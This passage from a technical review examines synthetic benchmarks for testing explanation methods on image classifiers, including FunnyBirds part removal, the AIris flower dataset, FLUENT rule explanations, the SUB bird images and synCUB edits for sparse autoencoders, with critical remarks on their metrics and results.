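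Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that single deletion assumes a simplified network that processes each part separately. They defend this assumption by noting that heatmaps also give each feature its own importance. This is true of heatmaps, but it doesn't establish that the importance they show for a part should equal the drop from removing that part alone. With only five parts, a designer could render all 32 combinations of present and missing parts for each test image and calculate the Shapley values exactly. The networks were trained on birds with any number of parts missing, so these pictures would still resemble their training images.

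Nauta and Seifert describe the same problem for repeated parts. If a tester masks one of a car's four tyres, a tyre prototype still matches another, so they recommend masking every patch that resembles the prototype. FunnyBirds avoids this version of the problem by treating each pair of wings, feet or eyes as a single part.

BagNet's heatmap shows exactly what each patch contributed, yet its correctness is only 0.76, which gives an idea of how high correctness can realistically go. One likely reason the score isn't higher is that removing a part both subtracts its contribution and uncovers the body or background behind it, which then affects the network's output.

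Rank correlation adds to this problem because it ignores the size of the differences. Suppose only the tail matters much to a network, and the drops for the other four parts are tiny and in an arbitrary order. An explanation that ranks the tail first and the others at random would have an average correlation of 0.5 and a correctness of 0.75. Low scores on VGG16 and ViT-B/16 could partly reflect mistakes about parts that hardly matter. The score of 0.59 for Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50 is harder to explain this way.

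### Other ways to change a part

The importance of a part also depends on what replaces it. *DECAF* (You, 2026) repeated the single-deletion test for RISE and came within 0.005 of the published scores on all three networks, so the protocol is reproducible.

You then ranked the parts by the size of the score change on removal, ignoring whether the score rose or fell. This ranking had a correlation of 1.00 with the official one on VGG16 and 0.98 on ViT-B/16, but only 0.76 on ResNet-50. The two rankings should differ only where removing a part raises the score, so removal probably raises the score quite often on ResNet-50. This may help explain why methods that do well on the other two networks rank the parts poorly on ResNet-50.

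The main experiment measured importance by painting over a part to match its surroundings or by giving it a different texture. The size of the change under another fixed edit predicted the resulting ranking of parts with an average correlation of only 0.32. Some of the disagreement was to be expected, since the networks had trained on birds with missing parts but presumably not on these edits. A new texture also leaves the shape of a tail intact, so a network that recognises tails by their shape would hardly react to it. The edits therefore measure different things, and a single heatmap can't match all of their results.

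The method that You proposes reveals the original and the edited picture gradually and records how the difference between their scores changes. It reached a correlation of 0.41 with the new ranking, compared with 0.30 for RISE and 0.27 for Integrated Gradients.

### Silhouettes, time series and tables

*FunnyNodules* (2025) examines correctness and contrastivity using a customisable set of synthetic medical images. In September 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the removal of parts from the original bird images to black-and-white images, time series and tables.

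The black-and-white images show each bird only as a silhouette. Classes that differed only in colour became identical, and keeping one from each such group removed only 3 of the 50 classes. Colour alone therefore rarely decides the class in FunnyBirds, whereas in single-6c it always does. A network may still use the colours, but a test on FunnyBirds can't show whether an explanation method would find a feature that consists of colour alone.

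Removing a part from a silhouette meant setting the part's pixels to the background value. When the part is an eye, this leaves a hole in the head. Rendering the bird without the eye would leave the silhouette almost unchanged, because the head is behind the eye. Some of the importance measured for the eye may therefore be due to the hole.

For the time series, they traced the outline of the silhouette and recorded the distance of each point from the centre, which gives up to 1,251 values per bird. To remove a part, they deleted it from the image and traced the outline again without moving the centre. This keeps the distances comparable, but an outline without a tail is usually shorter, so the points after the gap can shift to earlier positions in the series.

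The tables have three columns with values between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01. The label depends on whether the result of a fixed formula, in which the first column counts most, exceeds 0.6. The researchers lower one value by a single step instead of removing anything.

They compare an explanation $e$ with the measured importance $g$, both scaled to add up to 1, by their similarity and by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

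$$\mathrm{SIM} = \sum_j \min(e_j, g_j), \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \sum_j g_j \log\frac{g_j}{e_j}$$

In practice, a tiny constant is added to avoid dividing by zero. A perfect explanation has a similarity of 1 and a divergence of 0. If three parts have importances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the explanation gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the similarity is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.7, even though the order is reversed. A third measure, AUC-Borji, is the area under an ROC curve that compares the important places with randomly chosen ones, so a score of 0.5 is chance level.

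The table of results includes KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP values from altered copies of the input; T-SHAP, which does so for stretches of a time series; and LORE, which derives its explanation from decision rules.

| Method | SIM, silhouettes | AUC, silhouettes | SIM, time series | AUC, time series | SIM, tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | 0.50 | – | – | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | 0.51 | – | – | 0.64 |
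| DeepLift | 0.38 | 0.56 | – | – | 0.64 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.71 | – |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| T-SHAP, fixed windows | – | – | 0.42 | 0.49 | – |
| LORE | – | – | – | – | 0.78 |

On the silhouettes, LIME has the worst similarity but the best AUC and divergence. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute its AUC to the program that cuts the image into patches for LIME and KernelSHAP. The program separates the bird from the background, so both methods find the bird easily even if they don't identify which part matters.

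The three gradient methods have an average similarity of 0.38, with a standard deviation of about 0.43. This is close to the largest standard deviation possible for scores between 0 and 1 with that mean, so most images must have a similarity near 0 or near 1, and few can be near 0.38. Differences of a few points between methods are hard to interpret without knowing which images fall into which group.

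The classifiers' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, ranged from 0.63 for time series to 0.89 for silhouettes and 0.98 for tables. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that these differences don't affect the test, because they measure importance on the classifier itself. This is an advantage over using a mask that the designer fixes in advance.

The plain gradient's nearly perfect score on the tables follows almost directly from the definition of importance. Lowering a value by 0.01 and recording the change in the output is a standard way to approximate a gradient, so the test compares the gradient with an estimate of itself. Integrated Gradients instead measures how the output changes as the value goes from zero to its current level, so its lower score doesn't show that it measures this badly.

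## Testing explanations that name the colour or the part

Rendering a plant without its stem shows whether a network relies on the stem, but not which property of the stem matters. Suppose the plants in one class have a red stem covered with red thorns, and the plants in the other class have no stem. A network could classify these plants perfectly by responding to red on the stem, to thorns (as a network trained on the part-2c variant of an8Flower might), or to any stem. A heatmap that marks exactly the thorny stem gets a perfect overlap score in all three cases.

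The networks differ only in how their scores for the first class react to changes:

| Change to the plant | "The stem is red" | "The stem has thorns" | "The stem is present" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint the stem and thorns blue | falls | stays | stays |
| Remove the thorns | stays | falls | stays |
| Remove the whole stem | falls | falls | falls |

Hesse and colleagues removed whole parts from their birds, which produces only the bottom row. An explanation in words predicts a whole column, so a designer who can change one property at a time can check the prediction.

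The same gap exists in photographs. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* includes a heatmap for a Northern Flicker, a woodpecker, that highlights the bird's black eye and a red stripe on its head. The heatmap doesn't show whether their colour or shape mattered. The paper's method splits the relevance among the network's channels and, for each channel, collects example patches where it mattered most. For one channel, all the patches were red, so the researchers called it "red spot". They acknowledge that such names rest on their subjective reading of the examples. The patches alone can't show whether the channel responds to any red surface or only to small round ones.

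### Flowers drawn from five numbers

Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary*, created an early test for explanations that name properties. Their dataset, AIris, contains 6,000 drawings of flowers, each 128 by 128 pixels. Five numbers, chosen at random and independently, determine each flower: petal length (PL), petal width (PW), sepal length (SL), sepal width (SW) and a colour value (C) on a scale between red and magenta. A flower belongs to class A if it respects two limits:

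$$0.33\,(PL + PW + C) < 0.5 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.33\,(PL + PW + SL) > 0.4$$

All other flowers belong to class B. Sepal width does not affect the class. Larger petals can move a flower out of class A by crossing the first limit or into class A by crossing the second, and a heatmap would probably mark the petals in both cases.

The researchers trained a convolutional network that classified 98.75% of the test images correctly. An explanation of its answer consists of five weights, one per property. Their own method, DBA-ATT, finds them in four steps:

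1. Compress the image into ten numbers with a variational autoencoder, a network that can also turn such numbers back into an image.
2. Search for the nearest point at which the classifier's answer flips.
3. Generate 500 variations around that point and record the classifier's answers.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts these answers from the five properties.

The method never sees the original five numbers. It learns the properties from labels that record only whether each one is large or small.

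Vlassopoulos and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare the weights with the coefficients of the two limits on 50 test images. LIME-ATT is a version of LIME that uses the same properties but samples around the image itself. CEM-MAF searches for a similar image of the other class and lists how its properties differ. The global model fits one set of weights to the whole dataset.

| Method | Similarity to the nearest limit | Similarity to the better-matching limit |
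|---|---|---|
| DBA-ATT | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| LIME-ATT | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| CEM-MAF | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Global linear model | 0.40 | 0.45 |

As a baseline for the right-hand column, giving all five properties the same positive weight for every image would score about 0.76, and only DBA-ATT scores higher.

The comparison favours DBA-ATT, because the correct answer is the direction of the nearest boundary, which DBA-ATT looks for, whereas LIME approximates the class probabilities around the image. In a simpler version of the test, the researchers gave both methods the five numbers directly and had them explain the labelling rule itself. DBA reached 0.998 and LIME 0.77, so LIME's low score on the images doesn't come mainly from the autoencoder.

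Using independent random numbers to set the properties in AIris also avoids a problem that Vlassopoulos and colleagues describe for annotated photographs. If all the men in a set of portraits have short hair, the property "male" will include hair length. In AIris, no property can stand in for another in this way.

Some image properties, such as blur, have no location. On celebrity portraits, DBA-ATT indicated that a classifier for smiling women was sensitive to blur. Vlassopoulos and colleagues point out that highlighting pixels can't show this sensitivity.

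### Rules about invented shapes

*Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations that take the form of logical rules. Its synthetic dataset uses 16 visual concepts, each a distinct pattern with an invented name. A program places several of them at random positions and sizes on a tiled background. There are three classes with two rules each, and every image satisfies exactly one of the six rules. For example, an image belongs to the class Kallow if it contains an Alorn or a Vornex, and a Krad or a Zandool, but no Guffit, Smeek, Hebda or Wexil.

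Their method, FLUENT, starts from a pretrained vision network and trains a classifier for the three classes and a separate detector for each concept. It also measures how often the classifier and the detectors make mistakes. For a new image, it gives each rule $r$ the score

$$w(r) = P(\hat{\ell} \mid \ell_r) \sum_{c\ \text{satisfies}\ r}\ \prod_{i} P(\hat{c}_i \mid c_i)\,P(c_i)$$

Here $\hat{\ell}$ is the classifier's output, $\ell_r$ is the class the rule belongs to, $\hat{c}_i$ is the output of the detector for concept $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if the concept is really present and 0 if not. The sum covers every combination of present and absent concepts that satisfies the rule, and the product covers the concepts in the rule. FLUENT selects the rule with the highest score.

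Mirhaji and colleagues tried 12 pretrained networks on 300 test images. The table gives the accuracies of seven of them in percent, with the pretraining described in brackets.

| Network | Classifier | Concept detectors | Selected rule | Class implied by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (DINO) | 99.7 | 92.8 | 96.7 | 99.7 |
| Swin-B (ImageNet-22k) | 99.0 | 95.2 | 94.7 | 99.0 |
| ConvNeXt V2-L (with labels) | 99.3 | 93.3 | 93.7 | 99.7 |
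| ViT-B/16 (MAE) | 97.7 | 79.4 | 75.0 | 97.7 |
| ResNet-50 (torchvision) | 39.0 | 79.9 | 69.7 | 85.3 |
| ConvNeXt V2-L (without labels) | 94.7 | 56.9 | 54.0 | 94.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 40.3 | 73.6 | 47.7 | 67.3 |

A classifier built on the ConvNeXt network pretrained without labels performs well, but its rules are hardly better than guesses. Choosing the class equally well and then picking one of its two rules at random would be right 47% of the time.

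The ResNet-50 results show that the score depends on how well FLUENT describes the image. The classifier is right in only 39% of the images, while the selected rule implies the right class in 85%. The rule contradicts the classifier in two thirds of the images, so it can hardly explain the classifier's answers. When the researchers raised the number of positive and negative training examples per concept from 100 to 500 each, rule accuracy doubled from 35% to 70%, although the classifier stayed the same. Mirhaji and colleagues acknowledge that the selected rule doesn't reconstruct the classifier's reasoning.

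They also warn that the test doesn't rule out background shortcuts, and they don't say how they chose the backgrounds. If some tiles appear more often with certain concepts, a detector could learn the tiles and still do well. Placing the same shapes on different tiles would reveal this.

### Models with a known preference

A researcher can test whether an explanation names the right property by building a model that is known to depend on a chosen property. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built 130 such object recognition models, each combining two existing networks. In one example, the first network detects a bus and the second detects whether the bus is red. If it isn't, the model lowers its score for the bus. Other models depend on an object's material, its surroundings, or the age or gender of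 the person using it.

SAIA uses a language model to suggest what another model relies on and to test the idea on generated and edited images. Once it reaches a conclusion, it generates new images with and without the property and compares that model's scores. If the scores don't differ enough, it starts another round.

Li and colleagues also built ten models that depend on two properties, such as a bench being wooden and standing on a beach. SAIA named both properties for four of the five models that required both, but for only one of the five that accepted either. A version without the final check never found both. Li and colleagues suspect that SAIA stops once it has found one property. Five models per group are too few for precise rates. The agent also ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer language models have since surpassed. The built-in property is slightly uncertain too, because a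 network that detects "a red bus" may respond to more than the colour.

### Birds with the wrong crown

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that first predicts a list of properties, such as "yellow crown", and then derives the class from that list. In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) tested whether these predictions describe the image. They generated 38,400 realistic pictures of birds from 33 species, each with one property replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown.

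This was hard by prompting alone, because an image generator asked for such a bird tends to produce an ordinary blue jay. Bader and colleagues therefore generated two images in parallel, the blue jay and another bird with a yellow crown. At each step, the generator predicts what noise to remove from each image. Wherever the two predictions were similar, the researchers replaced both with their average. They averaged less as the images took shape.

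On real photographs, the best concept bottleneck models labelled about 96% of the relevant properties correctly. On the generated birds, models recognised the new property in at most 45.7% of cases, while people recognised it in 94.0%. Some models tend to answer "absent", which lowers their scores. But one standard model reported the old property in 48% of the images, although that property was no longer there. The model seems to have recognised the species and listed that species' usual properties.

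### Editing one property of a photograph

Each bird in this dataset is a new image, so no picture shows the same bird before the change. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) edited photographs to make before-and-after pairs, which they used to test sparse autoencoders. A vision network turns an image into a list of numbers, and each number often reflects several unrelated properties. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite this list in terms of features, only a few of which are active for any image. The hope is that each feature stands for one recognisable property.

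The test has three steps:

1. Find up to three features that are together active in the same real photographs in which annotators saw a given property, such as a spotted breast. The photographs come from CUB, a collection of bird pictures with labels for 312 properties.
2. Give the image generator Flux2 a photograph of a bird and a second photograph that shows the desired property. Instruct it to change only that property and to keep the bird's identity, pose and background.
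3. Check whether the features for the new property switch on and those for the old one switch off.

The edited dataset, synCUB, has 2,933 pairs and covers 43 properties. For each pair, $\delta_{\text{add}}$ is 1 if the features for the new property switch on, −1 if they switch off, and 0 if nothing changes. The value $\delta_{\text{rem}}$ records the same for the old property. The score is the difference between their averages:

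$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

Suppose Flux2 changes solid breasts to spotted ones. If the "spotted" features switch on in 40% of the pairs and off in 5%, $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is 0.35. If the "solid" features switch off in 30% and on in 10%, $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is −0.20. The score is then 0.55 out of a possible 2.

A companion dataset, synCOCO, has 2,534 pairs of images of everyday scenes. In each pair, Flux2 has removed all objects of one kind, such as umbrellas, from one image. This dataset tests the interpretation "the object is present", while synCUB tests interpretations about colours, shapes and patterns.

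The score was close to zero for untrained autoencoders and for random activations, as it should be. On the bird images, two earlier measures of how cleanly features separate properties barely distinguished trained autoencoders from random ones.

A good match on real photographs didn't guarantee the right response to an edit. When TopK autoencoders, a common type, were trained on the output of the vision network CLIP, the match kept improving up to 2,048 features, but the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. Klotz and colleagues recommend autoencoders of moderate size. This advice may not apply everywhere, because with another vision network, DINOv2, the decline was milder, and one type of autoencoder did best on the edited birds at the largest sizes.

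Looking at the four photographs that most strongly activated the matched features revealed several kinds of failure:

- For "orange upperparts", three of the four birds were orange underneath. The features had captured the colour but not the part.
- For "purple underparts", none of the birds had the property, probably because it is so rare in the collection.
- For "sports ball", all four scenes had to do with tennis, and one contained no visible ball.

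The orange birds present the same problem in photographs as the red flowers and red stems do in double-12c. A heatmap might well have marked the orange feathers correctly, but the name "orange upperparts" would still be wrong.

### What else an edit changes

In AIris, researchers change the sepal length by changing one number in the drawing program, which leaves the other four unchanged. An image generator redraws the picture, so it may alter a bird's beak while recolouring its breast. However, researchers can use its images to test networks trained on real photographs, whereas the cartoon birds of Hesse and colleagues require specially trained networks.

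Bader and colleagues generated 500 images for each combination of species and property and kept the 50 that another model rated most likely to show the property. People then checked a sample and found 98.9% of the labels correct. This is good evidence that the new property is visible, but the evidence that the rest of the bird stayed the same is weaker. The researchers removed combinations with excessive changes, though smaller changes could remain.

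For synCUB, a classifier flagged 54% of the edited pairs as doubtful. Four of the researchers helped review these and removed 130. They then checked a sample of 300 pairs without knowing which ones had been flagged. They rejected 10.7% of the unflagged pairs, and from this they estimate that about 10% of the dataset is still faulty. The true share may be higher, because they also rejected 20.7% of the flagged pairs in the sample, while the original review had removed only about 8% of flagged pairs. Their description also suggests that they kept some pairs in which the edit had changed a second property. They checked synCOCO more strictly, reviewing every pair they kept. They found that 36% of the pairs that had passed the automatic check were faulty, mostly because part of the object was still there.

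Klotz and colleagues also measured how often an edit switched on or off a feature matched to a property other than the one edited. This happened in 21% of cases on synCUB and 12% on synCOCO, which they consider low. The test can't distinguish cases where the edit also changed the other property, so the response was correct, from cases where the feature doesn't represent the property it was matched with. A designer could rule out unintended changes by using a rendered bird.

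For photographs, a control edit could show how much of the 21% comes from the editing itself. Flux2 could redraw a bird with a solid breast using another solid-breasted bird as the reference. No property should change, so if features still switched on or off, the editing would be the cause.
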